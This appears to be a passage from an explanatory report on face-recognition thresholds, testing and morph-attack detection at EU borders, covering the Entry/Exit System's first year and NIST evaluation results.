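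Testing against random records is also too easy, because many belong to people of the other sex or a very different age, whom an impostor would be unlikely to impersonate. Grother's slides show one algorithm at a threshold with a nominal FMR of about one in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35 from the same part of the world, false matches occurred as often as one in 1,550. An impostor who carefully chooses a stolen passport is therefore more likely to be accepted than the official figure suggests.

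### The national check against the passport

The EES has no stored face to compare with a first-time visitor's. Guidelines from Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, therefore call for a national check of the live face against the document before enrolment. If an impostor passes this check, the central database stores the impostor's face under the passport holder's name. An accurate central matcher will then confirm the impostor as the passport holder at every later crossing.

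*On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) points out that EU rules set performance targets for the central service but do not specify how member states should calibrate their own thresholds. The nearest equivalent is older advice on automated gates from Frontex (2015), which set a maximum false accept rate of 0.1% and recommended a false reject rate of no more than 5%, both calculated from single comparisons. The false accept limit is twice that of the central service, and the false reject limit is five times as high. Apila considers these limits out of date, and they are best practice rather than law. CEN (2025) has since published a technical specification for biometric checks against identity documents, CEN/TS 18139, but such specifications are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

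The 2015 guidance is still useful on method. It advises border agencies to set the threshold with images from their own gates rather than rely on the supplier's accuracy figures or standard settings. It also describes a way to do this without building a store of faces. The gate temporarily keeps the passport photographs of the last ten travellers, compares each new live face with all ten, saves the scores and deletes the oldest photograph, so each traveller supplies ten impostor comparisons. People close together in a queue are often relatives or compatriots, so this FMR may be higher than one measured on random strangers, and is probably closer to a careful impostor's chance of being accepted.

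Frontex recommends at least 30,000 such comparisons for a rate of 0.1%, in line with the Rule of 30. A gate would collect them from 3,000 travellers. A target of 0.05% needs 60,000 comparisons, which would take 6,000 travellers, and somewhat more in practice because each face appears in several comparisons. A busy airport could collect these within days if data protection law allowed it.

### Thresholds from synthetic faces

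Where authorities cannot use real travellers' images, computer-generated faces are an obvious substitute, because they depict no real person and a developer can make as many as the test requires. Apila tested whether a threshold set using such faces still works on photographs of real people.

Apila used two synthetic datasets. FLUXSyn-ID has 14,889 invented people, each with a document-style portrait and live-style images generated by a diffusion model. Syn-Multi-PIE has 10,000 invented people, made with an older type of image generator, with controlled changes in lighting and pose. Apila took three images of each person and about 100 million impostor pairs from each dataset. He also pooled the two datasets.

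The matcher was EdgeFace-S, a small network for devices with limited computing power. It has 3.65 million parameters, compared with about 65 million for ArcFace, but scores almost as well on a standard benchmark of face pairs (99.80% against 99.83%). Apila used the released model without further training. For each dataset, he set thresholds at five target FMRs between 0.1% and 0.001%, then applied those thresholds to other data.

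At a target false match rate of 0.05%, FLUXSyn-ID gave a threshold of 0.518 and Syn-Multi-PIE gave 0.663. The model was the same, so the difference came entirely from the faces. When Apila applied the 0.518 threshold to Syn-Multi-PIE, 1.558% of impostor pairs were accepted, 31 times the target. At that rate, a border authority would accept about 156 of every 10,000 impostors instead of the five it expected.

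Apila used two collections of real faces. Color FERET contains frontal photographs of 994 people, taken in controlled conditions similar to those for passport photographs. CFPW contains frontal photographs of 500 people, taken with uncontrolled lighting and expressions.

| Source of the threshold (0.05% target) | Threshold | FNMR, controlled photographs | FNMR, uncontrolled photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
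| FLUXSyn-ID | 0.518 | 0% | Below 14.21% |
| Both datasets pooled | 0.597 | 0.082% | 19.05% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.663 | 0.657% | 34.52% |

The upper bound in the first row comes from another of Apila's results. A threshold of 0.567 rejected 14.21% of genuine pairs, and a lower threshold rejects fewer. The rates for controlled photographs are based on few rejections. Of the 3,652 genuine pairs, 0.657% is 24 rejections and 0.082% is three. The 34.52% rate is more reliable because it is based on 21,735 pairs, though these came from only 500 people.

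All of these thresholds were too strict for real faces. The 0.518 threshold had an FMR of 0.0005% on the controlled photographs, a hundredth of the target, and the other two thresholds had even lower FMRs. Pairs of different real people scored 0.015 on average in both collections, while pairs of different invented people averaged 0.107 in FLUXSyn-ID and 0.199 in Syn-Multi-PIE. This suggests that the thresholds were too strict because the model gives invented people higher similarity scores than real strangers, so one set on invented people has to be higher to keep them apart.

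The dangerous error, a threshold that lets in too many impostors, therefore appeared only when Apila moved a threshold between synthetic datasets. He describes this as an analytical exercise, not a simulation of a border. On real faces, the error was rejecting genuine people. It is unclear how much of this was due to calibration, because Apila did not also set thresholds on the real photographs. Some of the 34.52% would probably still be rejected at a correct threshold, since small models perform poorly on such photographs.

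### The same thresholds against morphs

Apila also tested the thresholds on 2,175 morphs made from photographs of 102 people, comparing each morph with both people in it. A morphed passport is useful to a criminal only if it works for both the rightful holder and the impostor, so the second figure in each cell below matters most.

| Target FMR | FLUXSyn-ID: one person / both | Pooled: one person / both | Syn-Multi-PIE: one person / both |
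|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% / 73.4% | 97.2% / 41.6% | 83.4% / 13.6% |
| 0.05% | 99.4% / 63.4% | 93.7% / 29.9% | 74.8% / 7.6% |
| 0.01% | 96.9% / 40.8% | 77.1% / 8.8% | 50.3% / 1.8% |
| 0.005% | 95.0% / 32.8% | 67.9% / 5.1% | 40.5% / 0.7% |
| 0.001% | 56.0% / 2.5% | 43.4% / 0.8% | 21.3% / 0.2% |

("One person" is the share of morphs that matched at least the more similar of the two.)

The FLUXSyn-ID figures in the last row cannot be right. Their threshold of 0.630 is slightly looser than the 0.640 at which 83.4% and 13.6% of the same morphs passed, and loosening a threshold cannot make fewer morphs pass. The paper also gives the same Syn-Multi-PIE threshold, 0.708, for two targets but reports different results for them, so at least one of those entries is a misprint. Neither problem affects the figures for the 0.05% target.

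Meeting the EES limit does not ensure security against morphs. On controlled photographs of real strangers, the 0.518 threshold was already a hundred times stricter than the limit requires, yet it accepted 63.4% of the morphs as matches for both people. An authority that calibrated this model to exactly 0.05% on similar photographs would set a lower threshold and accept at least as many morphs. Raising the threshold to 0.663 cuts the share to 7.6%, but with poor photographs about a third of genuine pairs would then fail, so morphs need a separate defence.

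The experiment used only one small model, and a stronger one might separate faces better. None of the images came from a border, and Apila did not model differences between cameras. He expects conditions at EES checks to lie between those of his two real collections, so the share of travellers wrongly rejected could be anywhere from under 1% to more than a third. He advises using synthetic faces for development and a first estimate, then validating the threshold on real images from the intended setting, with a safety margin.

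### What the best algorithms can do

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) shows how far a better algorithm could narrow that range. Developers from any country can submit software for free, and NIST runs it on photographs that they never see. These include visa photographs, webcam pictures that officers took at US border crossings, and kiosk pictures taken without an operator. Neurotechnology, one of the competing developers, summarises the results as of 19 October 2026 in *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026). NIST's table then listed 451 algorithms, one per developer.

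| Photographs compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and border | 0.0001% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, heads at least 45 degrees apart | 0.0001% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 0.0001% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border and kiosk | 0.001% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

An FMR of 0.0001% is 500 times stricter than the EES limit, and NIST compares impostors only with people of the same sex, which makes the test harder still. The best algorithms, and many others, therefore have a wide margin on photographs taken by an officer. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported in March 2026 that the algorithm in 112th place rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs at this FMR.

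Matching is harder with kiosk pictures, many of which show the face from above, cut part of it off or include other people in the background. Even the best algorithm rejected 3.34% of genuine pairs, though it would reject fewer at an FMR of 0.05%. A country that plans to enrol travellers at unattended kiosks should not assume that an algorithm that does well on officers' photographs will also do well on kiosk pictures.

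Old software is another risk. Grother ran several algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. With a 2014 algorithm, 48% of pairs of strangers would score at least as high as the two Lennon photographs. With a 2024 algorithm, fewer than one pair in two million would. He recommends contracts that let the owner replace the algorithm regularly. Each replacement would require a new threshold.

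NIST's results are more useful for choosing which algorithm to buy than for setting its threshold, because a threshold based on American photographs reflects American cameras and the mix of people photographed.

### Measuring the photographs

Grother attributes most of the remaining errors to very poor images, long gaps between photographs, children and injuries. He describes a "capture envelope" within which face recognition works as expected. It sets limits on blur, shadow and resolution, and the head can be turned or tilted up or down by no more than about five degrees. Outside the envelope, the FNMR rises and the FMR can rise too, so poor photographs are a security problem as well as a nuisance. In his examples, an image of 32 by 24 pixels produced a high score against a different person, and turning the head increased both error rates.

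The EES rules are stricter about stored photographs than about the images checked against them. Live images sent to the central system must have at least 120 pixels between the eyes, and images for enrolment must meet a quality threshold. The European Commission made that threshold optional for live images used only to verify a traveller against the stored face, citing "practical reasons". Officers can therefore accept a mediocre image to keep the queue moving, but more matches will fail.

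Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) leads the development of OFIQ, an open-source program that gives countries a common way to measure the quality of face images. It produces an overall score and separate measures for particular defects. Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool* explains that 27 factors go into the overall score, and that a low score means face recognition with that image is likely to be less accurate. The program covers passport photographs, enrolment images from EES kiosks and live images at gates.

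OFIQ is also the reference implementation of ISO/IEC 29794-5:2025, the international standard on face image quality, according to Biometric Update's *EU-LISA takes on maintenance responsibilities for OFIQ*. eu-LISA expects OFIQ to make its systems more transparent and less dependent on a single supplier. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration* covers a user meeting in January 2026, where Christoph Busch of Hochschule Darmstadt, a German university, said that OFIQ predicted low match scores better than the other algorithms in a comparison using a NIST benchmark. The benchmark discards the worst-rated images step by step and measures how quickly the errors fall.

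OFIQ cannot be used to set a threshold, because it scores the quality of individual images and does not compare faces. It could help show whether a threshold is likely to transfer to a particular gate. If images from the gate score much lower than those used for calibration, the operator has evidence of distribution shift before travellers complain.

### Permission to test on real travellers

Apila and the eu-LISA policy brief agree that a system's accuracy should be measured on real data. EU data protection law makes this difficult because authorities may generally use personal data only for the purpose for which they collected it, so face images stored for visa checks can't automatically be used for testing.

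The EES is an exception because its founding regulation requires eu-LISA and national authorities to test with real, representative data during development. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommended doing so for the central matching service. The supervisor thought neither synthetic data nor a vendor's own results would give enough reassurance about bias. Before the EES opened, eu-LISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the service on nearly 500,000 records from the Visa Information System, with the supervisor's approval. Those records leave out visitors who need no visa. The EES is also not allowed to use visa photographs for its own matching, so any visa photographs in the test differed from the live images it now compares.

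The brief finds no clear legal basis for similar tests on the visa database or the Schengen Information System. Even if legislators created one, it would probably not cover other products that national authorities buy. A country choosing software for its passport checks could therefore be barred from testing it on the most suitable images in Europe.

Meanwhile it can use NIST's test results, though the brief warns that these may not always remain public outside the United States. Testing can also be interrupted, as in 2025, when NIST paused its face and iris tests for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

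The brief proposes a common repository of biometric data, for evaluation only, with no personal details beyond those a test needs, such as age and sex. It considers three sources:

- Records in the EU's central databases, the option it finds most feasible, though new legislation may be necessary.
- National databases, which some countries' laws may prevent them from sharing.
- Travellers who consent at the border. This could give the most realistic images of crossings, but nobody knows how many people would agree, and asking them would slow the queue.

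A testing platform would follow. It would first run vendors' algorithms automatically on the stored data, much as NIST does, and could later test complete systems, including cameras, in realistic or working conditions. The later stage would cost more but matters most for national thresholds. Germany's Biometrics Evaluation Centre has tested complete passport gates since it opened in 2021, but national laboratories like it generally do not publish their results.

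## The EU Entry/Exit System in its first year

The EES began operating at the borders of 29 European countries on 12 October 2025. Most of its known problems since then have involved failed equipment, missing records and border posts with no good way to carry on. A well-chosen threshold does not help when a kiosk freezes or an officer cannot open a traveller's file.

### A start in stages

The EES's 2017 founding law required every country to start using every function at every crossing point on the same day. Legislators later judged this too risky for the system and for passenger flows, so *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* spread the start over 180 days.

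| Deadline | Share of crossings each country had to register | Where it had to take faces and fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 10% | Nowhere yet |
| 9 January 2026 | 35% | At least half of its crossing points |
| 10 March 2026 | 50% | All crossing points |
| End of March 2026 | 100% | All crossing points |

During these months officers kept stamping passports. The EES database was missing many crossings, so officers had to ignore its automatic count of each visitor's remaining days and its list of overstayers (visitors who exceed 90 days in any 180-day period). They were also not allowed to decide against anyone solely because the database had no record of an entry or exit.

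On 10 April 2026 routine stamping stopped, the automatic count took effect and the ban on such decisions lapsed. That day countries also had to start relying on the system's normal fallback procedure, which the 2025 regulation had suspended during the start-up phase. If the central system fails, a border post must store its records in the national interface that connects it to the central system, or on local equipment if the interface fails too, and upload them later. Officers may write the details down and stamp the passport only if neither works.

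The stages followed the calendar and did not depend on test results. Countries had to report monthly on whether they were meeting the thresholds, but the thresholds applied only to registrations, not to waiting times or equipment downtime. A country could therefore pass every stage with three-hour queues. Most of the start-up also fell in the quieter months. Biometric Update's *Major air travel organizations urge EU to allow EES suspensions* reported that airport and airline associations warned in February that traffic at Europe's airports doubles in summer.

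### What the official figures count

The European Commission counted 66 million crossings in the first six months, according to Biometric Update's *EES records 66M border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction*. The Connexion's *EES flags nearly 7,000 Schengen overstayers since launch* (2026) adds, from the same Commission report, that officers had refused entry to some 30,000 people, about 7,000 of them for overstaying and 800 over security concerns. By early December the totals had passed 260 million crossings and 94,000 refusals, according to *EU border system records more than 94,000 entry refusals* (2026) from the Emirati news agency WAM. That is about 36 refusals per 100,000 crossings.

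The number of refusals is not an error rate, because a refusal is an officer's decision and the most common ground has little to do with biometrics. The Connexion's *What reasons might lead to entry refusal from EES system?* reports 19,985 refusals in the first quarter of 2026, of which 7,202 were of travellers who had not convinced the officer about the purpose and conditions of their stay. To calculate error rates, the Commission would need to know how many lawful visitors the system had wrongly flagged and how many people had crossed on someone else's passport. In January, the Commission described nearly 10,000 refusals as "preventing 10,000 illegal arrivals", according to Agence Europe's *Three months after its launch, 'Entry/Exit System' has recorded almost 20 million*. That description treats every refusal as correct, including any caused by a faulty record.

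The overstay figure is also weak evidence that automatic detection works. Nearly all of the 7,000 cases date from the period when officers had to disregard the automatic count and so should have worked out the days themselves. eu-LISA left overstayers out of its first quarterly report because the calculation tools could not yet provide reliable information, and out of the next because countries had not yet recorded all entries and exits.

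According to the first report, the EES had recorded 492,345 exemptions from fingerprinting by the end of 2025. The law grants these to children under 12 and people who physically cannot give prints. Officers normally fall back on fingerprints when a face match fails, but for these travellers they have only the passport and their own judgement.

### Software, staff and space

On the first day of full use, the Commission said that registering a traveller took 70 seconds on average when the EES was working at full capacity. *Entry Exit System disruptions on first day of full operations* (2026), a press release from the airline association A4E, described delays and missed flights that day. Both accounts can be true. Suppose 300 non-EU travellers an hour arrive at a hall with five booths (the figures are invented, apart from the 70 seconds). The booths can process 257 an hour, so someone who arrives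 after three hours waits 30 minutes. Faulty software or a missing officer could make that wait much longer, so the length of a queue isn't enough to identify its cause. If faulty software raises the time per traveller to 100 seconds, the same person waits two hours. If the software works but one of the five officers is missing, the wait is over 80 minutes.

Airports have reported all of these problems from the start. At the 10% stage, according to Travel Tomorrow, the airport association ACI Europe complained of missing or out-of-service kiosks, automated gates that could not process EES travellers, the lack of an effective pre-registration app, and too few border guards. By February, airports were recording waits of up to two hours. The airline association IATA (2026) warned of waits of four hours or more in July and August.

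Measurements from July are less extreme but still show a large increase. EuroProspects' *Inside the EU's New Border System That Answers to No One* cites data from the Financial Times and Qsensor, in which the average wait at Frankfurt Airport rose from 60 minutes a year earlier to 120. Peak waits rose from 80 to 120 minutes at Amsterdam and from 31 to 60 in Munich. In October the associations reported waits of up to five hours. The associations have an interest in the outcome because delays cost their members money, and airports that run the halls have a reason to stress the shortage of guards. In November a wider tourism alliance also named limited infrastructure as a cause, according to *Europa wciąż niegotowa na EES* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. None of these accounts shows how much of the waiting time is due to staffing, space or software.

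The software faults seem to be mostly outside the central system. According to eu-LISA's *Carriers Working Group of 14 April 2026* (2026), the Commission told carriers in April that the central system was functioning well. In May it reported no major issues. Industry groups also blame software and connectivity more than the central database. Gibraltar Chronicle's *Nine countries delay full EES checks amid technical problems* (2026) cites two faults described by The Sunday Times. In some countries, equipment collected facial images and fingerprints that never reached the central system. In others, officers could not open travellers' existing files and had to register them again.

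The EES can be unavailable to travellers at the border even when its central system meets its availability target, because the national connection and the kiosk must also work. If the central system is available 99.9% of the time, the national connection 98% and the kiosk 95%, and they fail independently, all three are available together only 93% of the time (0.999 × 0.98 × 0.95). The 2025 regulation required eu-LISA to confirm performance and availability targets for the central system, but it gave no figure and set no equivalent target for the whole chain from kiosk to central system.

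### Switching off the biometrics

During the start-up phase, a country could suspend the EES at a crossing point if equipment failed or queues became excessive. It could either record crossings without faces or fingerprints (a partial suspension) or record nothing (a full suspension). After 10 April, countries could use only partial suspensions, for up to six hours at a time, and only when exceptional traffic caused excessive waits. They had to notify the Commission and eu-LISA of each one within six hours.

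This option was due to end after 90 days, with an automatic extension of 60 days if fewer than 80% of the files from the start-up phase contained biometric data. It lasted until 6 September, which implies that more than one file in five had none. In July, *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints* (Corry, 2026) reported that the EU had rejected calls for a general suspension of the system while acknowledging queues at 20 "difficult spots".

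Since the deadline, border checks have not always followed the law. The Sunday Times reported that Brussels had informally let at least nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, put off full checks with no apparent time limit. The Commission declined to comment, but France's interior ministry confirmed that flexibility over kiosks and tablets would last until the end of the year, according to Biometric Update's *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*. Airports and airlines want a permanent right to suspend biometric registration. IATA's Thomas Reynaert said, "We're going to have a huge problem if we can't switch the system off."

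The argument for a right to suspend biometric checks is that a packed hall can be dangerous and officers can still inspect passports. But suspension weakens security. A first-time visitor's file has no facial image or fingerprints, so the next border post has nothing to compare the visitor with. Officers also lose the fingerprint search that could reveal an earlier registration under another name. An impostor who knows that an airport suspends checks on Saturday mornings can choose to arrive then. The loss of security is harder to assess when the arrangement is informal, because outsiders don't know how many crossings it covers.

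Officers must still record exits during a partial suspension, but some exits are missing from the system. In *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban*, Pasola describes how an officer in Marseille told the British novelist in October that she had overstayed, although she had spent only 23 of the previous 180 days in the Schengen area. The system had no record of her leaving Portugal in May. The officer warned her that she faced a €10,000 fine and a two-year ban if she returned before correcting the record. Dozens of readers sent similar stories to the consumer organisation Which?. One reader had several EES files, and an officer in Amsterdam told him that the automated gates rejected his passport because they could not select the right file. Pasola suggests a link between the missing exits and the suspensions, but these cases don't establish one or show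 how common the errors are.

Even a low rate of missing exits would affect many people. If half of the 260 million recorded crossings were exits and border posts failed to record one exit in a thousand, about 130,000 visitors would appear never to have left. The EES automatically flags visitors with no recorded exit once their permitted stay expires. Before April, a passport stamp could have proved that they left, but travellers now need to keep boarding passes or other evidence.

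### The wrong twin

In late May 2026, border police at Cluj airport in Romania stopped a British woman who was flying home. The EES showed that she had visited Amsterdam in April and never left. Her identical twin had made that trip, and had never been to Romania. The police questioned the woman for about 15 minutes, at first accusing her of lending out her passport, and then let her fly. Politico, her employer, published the story. A retelling in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, *Еднояйчни близначки объркаха новата гранична система на ЕС*, includes an analysis by Niovi Vavoula, a professor of cyber policy in Luxembourg who has advised legislators on the EES.

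Vavoula thinks the trouble probably began in Amsterdam on 12 April, when officers failed to record the twin's exit properly because the EES was not ready or had broken down. *Entry and use of data by competent authorities*, a chapter of the EU law that founded the system, requires a record of every exit. If the system breaks down, the border post must store the data and upload it once the fault is fixed. About six weeks after the twin's exit, the record was still wrong, and the ban on decisions based only on a missing record, which applied during the system's start-up, had lapsed.

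In Cluj, the police apparently linked the woman to her sister's file by her face. *Regulation (EU) 2017/2226* (2017) requires officers to search by passport data first. If that search finds a file, they compare the traveller's face or fingerprints with the ones stored in it. Border officers may therefore use a face alone to confirm an identity that the passport has already established, but not to search for one. The sisters shared a surname, birth date and nationality, but had different first names, passports and fingerprints. No realistic accuracy target for face matching would have prevented the confusion, because identical twins are the hardest case for any matcher.

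The officers then trusted the match over the passport. The regulation provides for a fingerprint search when a traveller's identity is in doubt. Vavoula concluded that the officers seemed poorly trained in telling the procedures apart, and called their behaviour "anchoring bias", relying on the first piece of evidence and neglecting the rest. The dates should also have made them hesitate, because a stay from April to late May lasts two months at most. The missing exit would have made her an overstayer only if earlier visits had used up some of her permitted days.

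According to Romania Insider's *EU's Entry-Exit border control system mistakenly identifies two identical twin sisters*, the Romanian border police said that the EES had worked correctly but their staff had not followed all procedures. The police corrected the data and gave the staff further training. Their explanation may be accurate for the software in Cluj, but it does not cover the exit in Amsterdam. The Commission declined to discuss the case and said that member states are responsible for the data in the EES and that it has no access to that data. It therefore cannot check for itself how many other files contain the same error.

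### Tests that could have come first

Tests of the central system alone could not have revealed most of these faults. A useful service-level target would be measured at the booth, cover everything an officer needs to process a traveller, and limit the length of each outage. A target of 99.9% availability allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and an airport would still meet it if all 43 minutes came in one outage on a busy Saturday morning in August.

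A load test should recreate the busiest hour, because daily averages hide the peaks. The load on connections to EU databases grew in the first six months, as daily fingerprint checks rose from about 17,000 to 87,000. Before opening, an airport could staff the real hall with the planned number of officers and send through volunteers, including families, first-time visitors and people whose kiosk registration fails. Timing each step would show whether the airport needs more staff, more space or better software. The staged start could also have served as a load test if each country had needed to meet a waiting-time limit before registering a larger share of travellers. But a country short of guards could then have delayed the system indefinitely.

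The founding law already requires every crossing point to be able to store records locally at any time as a fallback, and inspectors can check this with a drill. The operator would disconnect the central system during a normal shift, let officers continue for an hour and then restore the link. Each crossing should appear in the database exactly once, attached to the right traveller and marked as a fallback entry. The drill should include at least one pair of twins to test the matching. Inspectors could compare the exits with airlines' boarding counts, which do not depend on the EES. By the Rule of 3, showing that a border post loses fewer than one exit in 10,000 would take about 30,000 exits without a loss, so the drill would have to cover many shifts or several airports.

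## Attacks on automated face checks

A morph is a photograph blended from two people's faces, and it lets two unrelated people share one passport. An accomplice with no criminal record uses the morph to apply for the passport. The photograph looks enough like the accomplice for the passport office to accept it, and enough like the other person to get them through a gate. The passport is genuine, so checks on its chip and printing find nothing wrong.

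In 2020, several passengers on one flight had passed through e-gates with morphed passports before an alert Polish border guard caught one of them. They had paid €15,000 to €30,000 and wanted refugee status in Canada, according to *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*, a Biometric Update article on a talk by an official from Slovenia's interior ministry. Nobody knows how common such cases are. Ngan and Grother (2025) note in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance on using morph detectors, that the known cases came to light through traditional border and immigration work.

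The EES makes it harder for two visitors from outside the EU to share a passport. Once one of them has enrolled, the system holds that person's face and fingerprints, and the other should fail the comparison at the next crossing. This doesn't help if only the criminal ever travels on the passport. It also doesn't help if the passport comes from an EU country, because the EES does not register EU citizens.

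Officers often miss morphs too. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde presented a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as photographs of the fraudster. Teaching them about morphs improved their results by only 10 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, a report on a May 2026 workshop. Robertson advises staffing the front of the line with people who are naturally good at recognising unfamiliar faces.

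### How one photograph matches two people

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two templates, which is usually close to 90 degrees for strangers. If a morph's template lies exactly halfway between two strangers' templates, it is 45 degrees from each and scores 0.71 against both. The actual score is usually lower, because a live image never matches even a genuine passport photograph perfectly. But operators set thresholds to reject strangers, most of whom score well below 0.71, so a morph can lose some similarity and still match both people. This is consistent with Apila's test, in which most morphs matched both people at one of the thresholds.

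Developers train matchers to recognise people despite ageing, bad light and cheap cameras. A morph of two faces resembles a mediocre photograph of either person, so a matcher this tolerant may accept it for both. NIST measures the problem as the share of morphs that match both people when the threshold is set to a false match rate of 0.01%. *FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022), a set of slides, reports that an ordinary algorithm accepted both people for 39% of morphs and wrongly rejected 1.2% of genuine pairs. An algorithm designed to resist morphs accepted both people for only 4.8%, but wrongly rejected 11.2% of genuine pairs. At an airport with 20,000 rightful travellers a day, that would mean 2,240 wrongly rejected instead of 240.

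The trade-off is only a tendency, since another algorithm in the same slides did better than the ordinary one on both measures, at 24% and under 1%. Mei Ngan of NIST said in May 2026 that leading developers' miss rates on normal photographs had fallen markedly in seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna was slightly more hopeful at the same workshop. Her early results suggest that matchers are getting better at resisting morphs, but the morphs are improving as well. NIST hopes that developers who learn to tell twins apart will largely solve the morph problem too.

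### Detection from one photograph or two

A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph, which is often all a passport office has. It looks for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or distortions around the iris and nostrils. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a second one known to be genuine, such as the live image from a gate, and looks for signs that the two do not show quite the same person.

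Two error rates describe either kind, and ISO/IEC 20059, a 2025 standard on resistance to morphing, sets out how to calculate them:

- Morphing attack classification error rate (MACER) = morphs classified as genuine ÷ all morphs tested
- Bona fide sample classification error rate (BSCER) = genuine photographs classified as morphs ÷ all genuine photographs tested

MACER is the share of morphs missed, and BSCER is the false alarm rate. Since 2018, NIST has tested detectors on photographs that developers have never seen. The table draws on *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020), the 2022 slides, an August 2025 NIST release, and Ngan's May 2026 talk.

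| Results from | Detector | MACER at a BSCER of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | All four tested on a set of high-quality, hand-made morphs | 100% |
| July 2020 | Single-image | Generally above 88% |
| November 2022 | Leading differential | 9% to 36%, depending on the morphs |
| August 2025 | Best single-image, familiar morphing software | As low as 0% |
| August 2025 | Single-image, unfamiliar morphing software | Can exceed 60% by a wide margin |
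| May 2026 | A leading differential | About 28% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because NIST keeps adding new kinds of morph, most recently two made with diffusion models, a type of AI image generator. Even so, most of the improvement in differential detection came before 2023.

A false alarm rate of 1% is also high for a border. If one of an airport's 20,001 daily travellers carries a morph, the May 2026 detector has a 72% chance of flagging that traveller and will also flag about 200 innocent ones. In 2022, the leading differential detector missed every morph when NIST cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%. The summary table in NIST's running evaluation, *FATE MORPH* (last updated in January 2026), now compares detectors at 0.3%, a rate that would still cause 60 false alarms a day at this airport.

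Single-image detectors do badly on unfamiliar morphs because they learn the traces left by particular software. In the 2020 tests, an algorithm from the University of Bologna missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own techniques, while miss rates for other detectors and datasets were mostly above 88%. Printing and scanning the photographs, as happens with postal applications, raised the Bologna algorithm's miss rate by 49%. Most of the other algorithms classified nearly all scanned photographs as morphs, including the genuine ones.

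Newer methods may narrow this gap. Ramachandra (2026), in *R-FLoRA*, reports a single-image detector that outperformed nine recent competitors on four datasets with seven morphing methods, including in tests on a dataset not used to train it. This does not show that the detector is accurate enough for a passport office, and a month later Ngan still described unfamiliar morphs as a challenge for single-image detection.

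Differential detectors are more consistent because they usually build on face recognition and compare identities. NIST's 2025 release put the best of them at 72% to 90% of morphs detected, across both open-source and closed-source morphing software. Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki (2026), in *Face Re-morphing*, propose a method that shows how the second photograph helps. Their software blends the passport photograph with the live image and measures how much closer the blend is to the live face than the passport photograph was:

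Δ*s* = *s*(live, blend) − *s*(live, passport)

For a genuine passport, the software blends two photographs of the same person, so Δ*s* stays near zero. With the idealised angles used above, a morph is 45 degrees from the criminal's live face, and blending the two reduces the angle to 22.5 degrees. The similarity rises from 0.71 to 0.92, so Δ*s* is about 0.21. Jin and colleagues run separate tests with live images of the accomplice, to represent the passport application, and of the criminal, to represent the border check. One of their two datasets has only 102 genuine comparisons, so a single false alarm changes the measured false-alarm rate by about one percentage point.

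General-purpose AI models can also compare the two photographs. In *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Ramachandra and Li (2026) gave pairs of images to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and changed only the wording of the instructions. With a prompt they wrote by hand, it missed 70% of morphs. With the best of 50 generated prompts, chosen using photographs of other people, it missed 19.17% and raised no false alarms. The test had only 160 pairs, and 23 misses at that rate imply 120 morphs and 40 genuine pairs. By the Rule of 3, no false alarms in 40 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.5%, which would be far too high for a busy gate.

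All 23 missed morphs came from the oldest of the three techniques in the test, which aligns points on two faces and blends the pixels. Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology told the May workshop that diffusion morphs were the hardest to detect, yet GPT-4o missed none of them. A buyer therefore can't assume that a detector that catches the newest or supposedly hardest morphs will catch the rest. The provider of a commercial model may also update it without the border agency's agreement, which would make the agency's test out of date.

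### Setting up a detector and handling its alarms

Ngan and Grother's 2025 guidance advises agencies to set the detector's threshold according to the risk of fraud and the number of alarms their staff can investigate. A passport office that expects few morphs might choose a high threshold and accept missing more of them. A service that enrols people remotely might choose a low threshold and have flagged applicants visit an office, if one is within reach.

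The guidance's suggestions for e-gates are more debatable. If the matcher and the morph detector each wrongly reject 1% of travellers, and their errors are independent, the gate wrongly rejects almost 2%. The guidance suggests that an agency could compensate by making the matcher slightly less strict and accepting a possible increase in impostors. But a looser matcher also accepts more morphs, so the agency would need to test the two together to find out whether the gate had become any safer. The guidance also suggests skipping morph detection for passports from countries that take the photographs under supervision. This reduces false alarms, but it is safe only for passports issued after supervision began.

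When a differential detector raises an alarm, the guidance recommends sending the traveller to a second inspection if possible. An examiner looks for traces of blending and compares lasting features such as moles, scars and ears. The examiner then takes a new, high-quality photograph and compares it with the passport photo. If a poor gate image caused the alarm, the new photograph should match much better. If the match score is still far below normal for the same person, and the passport is too recent for ageing to explain the difference, the passport photo may be a morph. Fingerprints or iris images on the passport offer another check, because officials often collect them in person.

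Passport offices can also search their databases of past applicants to detect morphs. A genuine renewal photograph should return earlier photographs of the applicant with very high scores, whereas a morph tends to return lower scores or photographs of two different people. According to the 2022 slides, this is promising for renewals but ineffective for people not yet in the database.

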